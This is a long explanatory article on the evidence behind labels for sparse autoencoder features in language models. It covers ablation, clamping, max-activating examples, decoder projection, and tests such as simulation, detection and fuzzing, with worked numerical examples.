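# How ablation, clamping, max-activating examples and decoder projection support interpretations of sparse autoencoder features

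## What a feature is and what an interpretation of it claims

A large language model converts text into lists of numbers, transforms those lists through many layers, and predicts the next word or word fragment. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain these predictions from the numbers inside the model. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a sum of a few components from a very large set. Researchers call each component a feature and give features short labels, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", "Code error" or "Transit infrastructure".

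A sparse autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct its input accurately with few active components. People or language models label the features afterwards, so each label is a hypothesis. Researchers have defended these hypotheses with passages that activate the feature, tokens that its weights point towards, and experiments that switch it off or force it on. How well this evidence supports a label depends on what the feature does inside the model and on what someone claims by naming it.

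### The residual stream and the logits

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of n numbers for each one. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, then work by addition. Every layer reads the vector at a token's position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. The running total is the residual stream. In the notation of this section, the account that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give of its value after layer ℓ is

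x_ℓ = x_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), with k running from 1 to ℓ,

where x_0 is the token's initial vector. The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term transforms what is already at this one. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which makes the real arithmetic less tidy. But the additive form is what the experiments rely on: because the state is a sum, an experimenter can subtract one term, or enlarge it, and let the later layers run on the altered total.

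After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by its output matrix, the unembedding W_U, which holds one direction for every token in the vocabulary. This yields the logits, one score per possible next token. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable. Experimenters often use a single token's logit as their readout, the quantity they measure to see an intervention's effect.

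### The sparse autoencoder

Single neurons rarely get clean labels. As Barez and colleagues explain, one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. The usual explanation is superposition: the model stores more concepts than its space has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. An SAE tries to undo the overlap by giving itself far more components than dimensions and using only a few at a time. It takes the state x at one layer and computes, in the standard form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses,

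z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z is a list of m activations, one per feature, with m much larger than n. The decoder vector of feature i, written d_i, is column i of W_dec. In the second line, the reconstruction x̂ is therefore a constant plus z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … over the active features. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising or capping the number or size of the activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

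The function σ decides which features count as on, and SAEs differ in the rule they use. Suppose four features receive the raw values 3.0, 0.4, −1.2 and 1.1. ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps the rest, leaving 3.0, 0.4, 0 and 1.1. JumpReLU also zeroes everything below a threshold, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves 3.0, 0, 0 and 1.1. In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each feature has its own learned threshold. TopK keeps the k largest values, which with k = 2 gives the same result here as JumpReLU. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) notes that a threshold lets the number of active features vary from token to token, while TopK does not. TopK can therefore set a feature to zero on a passage about its own concept only because k other features were stronger there.

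Even a good SAE misses part of the state. The SAE error term is what remains:

e = x − x̂

In the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves as much as a third in e. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) puts forward the hypothesis that a significant portion of such error consists of linear features the SAE never learned. There is at least a hint of missing features in Claude 3 Sonnet: the model could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. (Several broader features could still pick out a borough jointly, so a missing feature does not prove missing information.)

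The error term also matters for how interventions work. In the clamping procedure that Templeton and colleagues describe, the experimenter changes one activation from z_i to a chosen value c, decodes again, and adds the old error back unchanged. Everything except one term cancels, and the new state is

x′ = x + (c − z_i) d_i

Setting c = 0 removes the feature, and setting c to a large value forces it on. Both edits change the state only along d_i, so any trace of the concept in e remains after the feature is removed.

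Activations have no natural unit, because halving every activation of a feature and doubling its decoder vector leaves the reconstruction unchanged. For this reason, Templeton and colleagues state clamping strengths as multiples of the feature's maximum activation over the training data. An activation of 8 is hard to interpret without knowing how high that feature's activations usually go.

### The reading side and the writing side

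Each feature i has an encoder vector, row i of W_enc, which sets how strongly the feature responds to the current state, and a decoder vector, d_i, which sets what the feature contributes when it is active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as this pair, whereas much earlier work identified it with the decoder vector alone. *Llama Scope* (2024), on SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, also distinguishes an "encoder view" from a "decoder view".

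A feature's encoder and decoder vectors usually point in similar but not identical directions. Liu and Deng measured the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In SAEs for Gemma-2-9B the average was about 0.8 per layer, dropping to about 0.55 in early layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B it was well below the Gemma values throughout. Even with a cosine of 0.8, a feature can have a large effect in a direction it doesn't respond to. For example, in two dimensions, an encoder vector of (1, 0) and a decoder vector of (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. The feature responds only to the first coordinate, but when it fires at 5 it adds 4 to the first coordinate and 3 to the second. If later layers mostly use the second coordinate, the passages that activate the feature will be a poor guide to what it does.

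So evidence about what activates a feature is not automatically evidence about what the feature does, or vice versa. Setting z_i to zero removes the feature's contribution through the decoder, and Liu and Deng point out that it therefore cannot test a claim about which inputs activate the feature. Conversely, Templeton and colleagues warn that in principle "a feature could consistently respond to something, and then have no function".

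### Four claims behind one label

Somebody who calls a feature "Golden Gate Bridge" may be asserting any of four things.

The more modest claim is about firing, that the feature is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. This claim requires both precision (the text is about the bridge when the feature fires) and recall (the feature fires whenever the text is about the bridge). For the Claude 3 Sonnet feature with this label, Templeton and colleagues found that the highest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments, so the label fits strong activations better than weak ones. Recall was harder to measure, but as a basic check they confirmed that the feature fires strongly on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

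A necessity claim is about the effect of removing the feature. One example is that the model less often completes "The bridge from San Francisco to Marin County is the" correctly when the feature is off. A sufficiency claim is that forcing the feature on produces bridge-related behaviour where there was none. This happened when the Anthropic team clamped this feature to ten times its maximum activation and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

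The representational claim is stronger than any of these. It is that the model encodes the bridge in this feature and uses the feature as a variable in its own computation to keep track of the bridge. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that successful steering does not establish this. A direction that reliably shifts behaviour can be used to control the model, but it may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and steering may exploit a shortcut that the model does not ordinarily use.

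One of these claims can be true of a feature when another is false. A feature can fire on every mention of the bridge but write in a direction that later layers don't use. Another could fire on fog but make the model write about the bridge when clamped to a high enough value. A feature that fires on nearly all text may be necessary for a correct answer about the bridge only because removing it makes the model worse at everything. Templeton and colleagues found that a "Code error" feature fired on bugs in Python, C and Scheme but not on typos in English prose. They said that this supported only a claim about activation, and ran separate clamping experiments to test whether the feature affected behaviour.

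Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Under that definition, calling an SAE unit a feature already asserts most of what an experiment would have to show. That is a reason to use "feature" only as a name for the unit and leave open whether it meets the definition. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the reported method supports. Their count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely by convention, so it measures ambiguous wording more than false findings. Labels are ambiguous too, because a two-word label has no verb to specify how the unit relates to the concept.

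### Four methods

Four methods supply most of the evidence. To collect max-activating examples, a researcher runs a large corpus through the model and reads the passages where the feature's activation is highest. The reasoning becomes circular if the researcher uses the same passages both to choose the label and to prove it. Decoder projection multiplies the decoder vector by W_U and lists the tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses. In ablation, the researcher sets the feature's activation to zero or to an average value during a run and measures how the readout changes. In clamping, the researcher holds the activation at a chosen value, usually a high one, and looks at what the model produces.

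Max-activating examples and decoder projection are observational methods because they leave the model's computation unchanged. Decoder projection needs only the weights, not text. Ablation and clamping are interventions, and both apply x′ = x + (c − z_i) d_i with different values of c. Researchers normally use ablation to test whether an outcome that is present goes away, and clamping to test whether an absent outcome appears.

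Joshi and colleagues place such questions on the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. For example, even if a feature correlated perfectly with mentions of the bridge, some earlier part of the model could be causing both the feature and the behaviour.

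### Necessity and sufficiency

Barez and colleagues give the standard definitions. A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Neither definition fits SAE experiments without changes. Clamping forces one feature on while the rest of the model still processes the prompt, whereas the definition of sufficiency requires everything else to be inactive. Experimenters must also specify what they mean by "remove" and "behaviour" before they can run the test.

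Whether feature i is necessary for an outcome depends on the chosen set of inputs, replacement value and readout. It is necessary if setting z_i to the replacement value on those inputs lowers the readout by at least a margin stated in advance.

Feature i is sufficient for an outcome if setting z_i to a given strength, in a set of contexts where the outcome was absent, raises a given readout to a level stated in advance. The claim covers only those contexts, that strength and that readout.

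The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) slightly prefer replacing a component with its average, because zero has no special meaning for most parts of a model. For an SAE feature, however, zero means "off", which is its normal state. The choice hardly matters for a rare feature. If it fires at 8 on one token in a hundred and is off otherwise, its average is 0.08, so either replacement removes nearly all of the 8. The choice matters more for a feature that stays between 4 and 6 on every token. Replacing it with its average of 5 shifts it by at most 1, while zeroing it shifts it by at least 4 and puts the model in a state it never normally enters.

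Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard for necessity. They treat it as a counterfactual claim about a particular prompt, which requires a model of what stays fixed when the component is removed. It is easy to rerun a network on the same prompt with one number changed, but the experimenter must also decide how the rest of the network may respond, and that choice can determine the result.

### An OR circuit and an AND circuit

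Two toy circuits show how much necessity and sufficiency can differ. Each has two features, whose activations z1 and z2 are normally 0 or 1. The OR circuit computes min(1, z1 + z2), and the AND circuit computes min(z1, z2).

| Starting point and intervention | z1, z2 afterwards | OR output | AND output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on, no intervention | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on, remove z1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
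| Both on, remove both | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both off, force z1 on | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only z2 on, force z1 on | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the OR circuit, each feature is sufficient for the output and neither alone is necessary. A researcher who ablates them one at a time sees no effect either time and may conclude that both are irrelevant, although together they produce the whole output. In the AND circuit, each feature is necessary and neither alone is sufficient, so forcing them on one at a time gives two misleading null results. Heimersheim and Nanda draw the same lesson from gates of this kind, that the result of a necessity test does not imply the result of a sufficiency test, or vice versa.

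The bottom row shows that the effect of changing z1 depends on whether z2 is on. When z2 is already on, forcing z1 on is enough to switch the AND output from 0 to 1. When only z1 is on, removing it switches the OR output from 1 to 0, so z1 is necessary on that input. The result also depends on how the output is recorded. If both OR features are at 0.8, the output is 1, and removing one feature lowers it to 0.8. This is a 20% drop if the experimenter records the value, but no change if they record only whether it exceeds 0.5.

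Clamping a feature beyond its normal range can make it look sufficient by itself when it ordinarily needs another feature. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) builds its gates from ReLU functions: 1 − ReLU(1 − x) for OR and ReLU(x − 1) for AND. If x is the sum z1 + z2, the OR gate is identical to the one above. The AND gate matches min(z1, z2) when both activations are 0 or 1, but can differ at other values. Clamping z1 to 2 while z2 is 0 leaves min(z1, z2) at 0, but ReLU(x − 1) becomes 1. This could affect real experiments, because Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results.

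OR-like redundancy also occurs in trained models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads, which do little until an experimenter ablates the head that normally does a job, then take over part of that job. In one study they cite, the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a component that adds 2 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.6. That effect is still visible, but it would fall below a strict threshold for "necessary".

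The mismatch can occur even without backup. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) compares ablation with patching, which copies a component's value from one run (the donor) into another (the receiver). In an idealised model where components add up and a linear score determines the decision, Khemais proves that patching moves the score in proportion to the difference between donor and receiver, whereas ablation moves it in proportion to the component's level in the receiver. Suppose a feature has weight 1 in the score. If its value is 3 in the donor and 0 in the receiver, patching moves the score by 3 and ablation does not move it. If its value is 5 in the donor and 4 in the receiver, patching moves the score by 1 and ablation moves it by 4. Either effect can therefore be larger than the other, and Khemais constructs pairs of inputs on which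 patching any single component flips the decision but ablating a single component never does. An SAE feature has the same form as his components, an activation times a fixed direction, though in a real model the layers that take it as input are not linear.

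## Max-activating examples and the point at which they become circular

Researchers label most SAE features by looking at their max-activating examples. Lists of these examples take little effort to produce and are often striking, and a researcher can easily use the same list both to choose a label and as evidence that the label is right.

### From corpus to label

The researcher runs a corpus through the model, records the feature's activation at every token, and scores each passage, usually by its highest activation. The ten or twenty passages with the highest scores are the max-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues drew theirs from the top 20 inputs in the SAE's dataset and coloured each token by activation. The colouring shows where the feature fires, which may be at only one token in a long passage. In models of this kind, the activation at a token depends only on that token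 and the text before it.

A typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), and each comes with dozens of passages, so reading them all by hand is impractical. Language models therefore write most labels. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the approach for single neurons, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of the older GPT-2. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 50,000 examples and generated labels from the top 20. Their prompts listed each token beside its activation.

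In 2024 EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, simplified the format by putting brackets around the tokens where the feature fires. In one illustration, the bracketed phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", which a person or a model might label "idioms". EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

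Researchers choose the corpus, the length of the passages and how many of them the labeller sees, and each choice can change the label.

### Three labels that fit the same twenty passages

Suppose all twenty of a feature's top passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge. "Golden Gate Bridge" fits them, and so do "San Francisco landmarks" and "suspension bridges". Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence E on two rival labels A and B:

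odds of A over B after E = odds before E × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Let E be the observation that all twenty passages match the label. A feature for this one bridge would produce a matching list, but so would a feature for landmarks or for suspension bridges, since every passage about the bridge is also about a landmark and a suspension bridge. The probability of E is 1 under each hypothesis, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

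The passages do rule out some labels. Suppose the researcher starts with ten equally likely candidates and the passages rule out seven, such as "Arabic script". The remaining three rise from 10% each to 33% each. If the researcher then picks "Golden Gate Bridge" and checks it against the same twenty passages, all twenty will match, but the label's probability will stay at 33% because the elimination already used that evidence, even though "20 out of 20" looks like a perfect test score in a paper.

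The same problem arises even when there is no rival label. A labeller who rejects every description that doesn't fit the examples will end up with one that does, so the probability of a fit is 1 whether or not the label is right about the feature. Evidence is circular in this sense when it could not have counted against the label.

It is reasonable to give a narrow label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" some credit when all twenty top passages fit it. How much credit depends on how strongly the feature would fire on other landmarks, and the twenty passages contain no information about that. If a landmarks feature fired equally on four equally common landmarks, the chance that all twenty passages would be about the same one, named in advance, would be (1/4)^20, or about one in a trillion. But the list contains only the strongest activations, so a landmarks feature that reaches 9 on the Golden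 Gate Bridge and 6 on Alcatraz will produce twenty bridge passages every time, provided the corpus mentions the bridge often enough.

*Case Study*, an assessment of SAE features on the Mechanistic Validity website, argues that it is circular to confirm a label with the same top examples that suggested it. It adds that researchers rarely rule out other explanations. For example, a "deception" feature might respond to formal language combined with negation. But the page goes too far when it says that checking whether a "deception" feature fires on deceptive text is circular because the feature was defined by its activations. Activation data can test a label as long as the labeller did not use the same data to choose it. If someone who had never seen the top passages collected the deceptive texts, the feature could easily stay off on most of them, and the label would fail the test.

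### New passages from the top, and models that mark their own work

A researcher can avoid reusing the list by testing the label on new passages from the same top range, but this mostly catches labels that are too narrow. EleutherAI discusses a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If one top passage in ten has "won't", there is a 12% chance that a list of twenty contains none, and the labeller would then write "'stop' after 'don't'". Another hundred top passages would almost certainly reveal the mistake. They would not show that the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because they all contain that word. They also would not distinguish between the three bridge labels if the whole top range is about the Golden Gate Bridge.

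Adding random text is of limited help. Bills and colleagues scored labels on a mixture of top passages and random ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) points out that a sparse feature is off in most random text, so this mixture in effect tests whether a label can tell large activations from zero. A vague label such as "English prose" would fail, but "suspension bridges" would probably pass, because few random passages mention any suspension bridge. OpenAI reports that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and its summary of the work carefully describes such labels as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

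Another problem arises when the same language model writes the label and judges it. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop and note that there is no correct answer to check against. The model can repeat the mistake that produced a wrong label when it judges that label, which makes its approval weaker evidence. Suppose an independent judge approves 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, so that its approval has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the model that wrote the labels judges them instead, and repeats its misreading in two thirds of the wrong cases, it might approve those at the 90% rate and the rest at 30%. It would then approve 70% of wrong labels overall, and the ratio would fall to about 1.3.

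How much this matters depends on the judge's task. If the judge only decides whether a label suits some passages, the result depends entirely on its reading of them. Bricken and colleagues instead had Anthropic's model Claude write the label and then, using only that label, predict how strongly the feature would fire on tokens it had not seen. They compared the predictions with the feature's real activations, which Claude could not influence. A model might still write labels that it can decode but people can't. Bau Lab mentions this worry and reports that Bills and colleagues checked that people also preferred the high-scoring labels.

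Kim and colleagues propose having three language models write labels independently, scoring the labels on three metrics, and having a person decide cases that look doubtful. Agreement among the three models is better evidence than one model's assessment of its own label, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may only reflect biases the models share.

### What the passages show without circularity

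The top passages need not have anything describable in common, and often they don't. Bricken and colleagues studied a small one-layer transformer and had an annotator score features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not even form a hypothesis. The median score for a range of a feature's activations was 12, and anything above 8 seemed "quite interpretable". The rubric also gave credit for sensible output tokens, so not all of those points came from the passages. As a control, the team shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features fired on a single token, and the researchers could not find interpretations of the others that made much sense.

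*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests whether features are interpretable without labeling them. In intruder detection, an evaluator sees several passages on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Nobody writes a description, so there is none to fit to the data. Human and language-model scores correlated at 0.84, which is some evidence that the models picked up patterns that people also see. Both humans and models did best on the strongest activations.

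Clear failures also show what max-activating examples can miss. EleutherAI describes a feature that activated most strongly on function words and punctuation, and the labelling model found no pattern in them. The feature turned out to promote female pronouns, which the activating passages would not have revealed.

The passages also help narrow down what to test next. The three bridge labels can be tested against each other on texts for which they make different predictions. "San Francisco landmarks" predicts that the feature fires on text about Alcatraz, "suspension bridges" predicts that it fires on text about the Brooklyn Bridge, and "Golden Gate Bridge" predicts that it fires on neither. The likelihood ratio between two labels is no longer 1 on a text where their predictions differ.

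### How little of a feature's activity the list covers

A label that fits a feature's entire top activation range may still be wrong about most of the feature's activity. The counts below are for a hypothetical feature that fires on 100,000 tokens of a corpus and never exceeds an activation of 10.

| Activation | Tokens | About the Golden Gate Bridge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 200 | 198 | 99% |
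| 6 to 8 | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| 4 to 6 | 4,000 | 2,400 | 60% |
| 2 to 4 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 20% |
| 0 to 2 | 80,000 | 4,000 | 5% |

The top twenty examples for this feature could easily be 100% about the bridge. A sample with equal numbers of tokens from each of the five bands would be about 55% bridge, and a random sample of the tokens on which the feature fires would be about 10%. Weighting every token by its activation, using the midpoint of each band, gives 21%. All four numbers are correct, so a researcher who reports only one can make the label look very accurate or very inaccurate.

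Bricken and colleagues write that many neurons that respond to unrelated things look as if they have one meaning "if you only look at top dataset examples". To avoid this, they divided the activation range of each feature or neuron into 11 equal intervals and scored samples from each interval against a hypothesis based on the whole range. The annotator scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons, and samples from the higher intervals fitted the hypotheses better.

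The best-documented feature in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to Arabic script. Its label can be checked without relying on anyone's reading of the passages, because Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters, assigns Arabic script its own blocks. Of all the tokens on which the feature fired, 81% were Arabic. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. The label is therefore wrong for most of the weakest activations, but it is still informative about them, because only 0.13% of the training tokens were Arabic and 25% is roughly 190 times that rate.

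No such external check existed for the more abstract features of Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the label for roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features, and they checked some of the ratings by hand. They had picked features with straightforward interpretations, so the results do not describe a typical feature. As with the bridge feature, weaker activations matched the label less well for all four features.

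Scaling Monosemanticity gives several possible reasons why a feature's weak activations fit its label less well. The model may use activation strength to express confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or overlapping directions may interfere with each other. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only in weak activations, and a list of top passages would hide that error. Some weak activations did have a recognisable connection to the label. For example, the "Transit infrastructure" feature activated weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

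Labelling methods have partly adapted. EleutherAI compared labels written from the top 10, 20 or 40 passages with labels written from passages sampled across the whole range. The top-only labels were narrow and did worse on weaker activations. The test explains some of that gap, because its passages also came from the whole range and a label does better on the kind of text it was written from. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for units of image models, where methods that looked only at the strongest inputs gave overly specific descriptions. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gives the labelling model 40 passages, four from each tenth of the distribution. But for the invented feature above, about 36 of those 40 passages would have nothing to do with the bridge, and most likely none would come from the band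 where the label is almost always right.

### The dispute over weak activations

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, AIZI (2024) objected to naming features after their strongest examples. He estimated by eye from the published graph that "Golden Gate Bridge" is a good description of under 10% of the feature's activations. The median activation was irrelevant to the bridge by the Anthropic team's own rubric. He compared the label to calling water "the drowning liquid". He also complained that the evenly spaced samples on Anthropic's feature pages don't show what fraction of all activations each interval contains.

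Templeton and colleagues had already written in the paper that they expected very weak activations to mean little. They had observed that rounding these down to zero could make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse, and they argued that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. In the comments under the post, one of AIZI's co-authors agreed that nobody should interpret a feature by its maximum activation, but said that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. He proposed weighting each activation by its size.

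Weighting tokens by activation is fairer than counting them, but it doesn't settle the matter. In the invented example it raises the label's share only from 10% to 21%, and the weakest band still supplies 52% of the total activation because it contains so many tokens. Weak activations may therefore have a large combined effect, even though each one does little. The argument from impact is also less secure in large models. Bricken and colleagues could make a strong case for it in their one-layer transformer, where a feature's effect on the logits is close to proportional to its activation, but they describe the support for it in deeper models as conjectures and heuristic arguments. The commenter raised the related concern that if later parts of the model use a feature's weak activations in some other computation, a label that fits only the strong ones leaves that computation unexplained.

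Much of the disagreement depends on how the label will be used. AIZI accepted that the label was good enough for clamping a feature to a high value, where strong activations are what matter. His example of a bad use was an alarm that shuts a system down whenever a "Code error" feature fires. With the invented counts, an alarm triggered by any activation would be wrong 90% of the time. Raising the threshold to 6 would make it right 92% of the time, but it would then miss 91% of the bridge-related tokens on which the feature fires. Anyone using a label to monitor a model needs to know about weak activations, which a top-twenty list leaves out.

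Even careful evaluations sometimes leave out weak activations. In June 2024, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described a blind comparison of SAE types in which evaluators saw the top passages and only the first seven activation intervals. Two of the SAE types had recognisable patterns of low activations, which would have let evaluators identify them.

### Different corpora, different concepts

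A top-twenty list also depends on the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the classic demonstration, though it predates SAEs and concerns neurons in BERT, a 2018 Google language model. The researchers collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers in BERT's final layer at the special token that opens the sentence, and treated each number as a neuron. For each source, they then listed the ten sentences with the highest values for a given neuron.

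The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three sources. On Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they were historical statements that began with a date, such as one about an RAF pilot in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters pulling a document from a briefcase or a walkie-talkie from a coat. Any one list would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have been unrelated. Across the four sources, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

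The study had two controls, random sentences and random directions. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But they also found patterns in 82% of the sets from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers that nobody would expect to represent anything. A shared pattern is therefore good evidence that the top passages have something in common, but poor evidence that the model has devoted that particular unit to a concept.

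Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's space, and a simple linear classifier could tell most of them apart. Second, sentences that lie close together within a corpus tend to be about similar things, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster with a theme. Third, annotators differ in how many patterns they find, from 0.56 per direction for the strictest to 1.6 for the most generous. However, within any single corpus, the frequency of a common word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. This held in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, so a few directions do seem to carry a stable meaning.

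SAE features should be less prone to this. A BERT neuron has a value on every sentence, so every corpus has ten top-ranked sentences, whereas a sparse feature can stay off when its concept is absent. But weak activations cause the same problem. In a corpus that never mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, the invented feature would still fire weakly on many tokens, and its top twenty examples might suggest the label "monuments". Comparing those activations with the feature's maximum on a broader corpus would reveal the mistake.

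*From Input to Output* (2026) reports a close counterpart for SAE features. One feature had 45 example passages on Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, and most of them highlighted the English word "the". The researchers then ran the model's whole vocabulary through a short template and found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the 45 passages. These tokens, together with related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, suggested a multilingual pattern of words for location. This is a single illustrative feature, and tokens in a bare template are hardly natural text, but a reader of the directory would have had no hint of the location pattern.

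Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured a related failure across many features. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert between the two without loss, so a sentence can change script while keeping its wording and meaning. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Google's Gemma-3-27B. He selected features whose Neuronpedia labels described content and that fired at the end of both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. If such a label is right, the feature should also fire on the Serbian version.

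At layer 53 of 62, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases and 30.1% of Serbian sentences. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. Karne had chosen the features because they fired on the English originals, which biases the comparison somewhat in favour of English, so he treats the gap as an upper bound. The comparison between Serbian alphabets doesn't have this bias, and the features missed 25.6% of sentences in Latin script and 34.6% in Cyrillic. Labels from two different language models gave almost the same ratio. A manual check of some features that had missed sentences found that their labels were largely accurate on their own top passages, so rereading those passages would not have revealed the problem. A more general feature may fire in Serbian where the specific one does not,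 in which case the model still represents the content and only the label's coverage has failed.

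## Testing a label on inputs that did not produce it

If a feature's label is "idioms", the feature should fire on idioms that the labeller never saw and stay off elsewhere. Checking this tests the label only if the test passages played no part in choosing it and a wrong label would probably do badly on them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, checked the second condition by giving features random labels. These had a median score of 0.51 on two tests where guessing would give 0.5. Labels that a language model wrote from activating passages had medians of about 0.75.

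### Precision and recall

A label has low precision if the feature fires on text that doesn't fit the label, and low recall if the feature stays off on text that does. (EleutherAI swaps the two terms because it treats the label, not the feature, as the classifier.) The table uses invented counts for the earlier example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". "Stop" occurs in 1,000 test passages, following "don't" in 90, "won't" in 10, and neither in 900.

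| Label | Passages that fit | Passages where the feature fires | Both | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 90 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 100% |
| the word "stop" | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 10% |

The broadest label has perfect precision but very low recall. The evidence against it is the 900 passages where the feature stayed off, and a list of activating passages would include none of them.

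A label can have low recall without being too broad. If a feature fires on an arbitrary tenth of the passages about its concept, for example, no short description would fit it better.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bricken and colleagues tested labels by simulation, in which a language model predicts activations from the label alone. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which doesn't depend on their scale. For example, predictions of 0, 0, 4 and 1 for real activations of 0, 0, 8 and 2 score a perfect 1. Simulation catches labels that point to the wrong tokens or get the order of strong and weak activations wrong. It is worse at catching labels that are too broad. As EleutherAI points out, a simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" could predict activation on every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

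A more demanding test would run the language model on the predicted activations instead of the real ones. If the labels captured everything that mattered, the model's performance would barely drop. According to *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, an attempt at this had mostly negative results.

In detection, a judging model uses the label to decide only whether the feature fires somewhere in a passage. Paulo and colleagues showed the model five shuffled passages at a time. For each feature, they used 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. Detection catches labels that describe the wrong kind of passage, but not labels that pick out the wrong word in the right passage.

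Fuzzing catches that second mistake. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. EleutherAI marked fifty passages per feature correctly and twenty incorrectly, choosing the wrong tokens at random. A judge that accepted every passage would be right 71% of the time, so EleutherAI averaged the accuracy on the two groups, which gives such a judge 50%. The averaging mattered because the judge was very poor at recognising incorrect marks.

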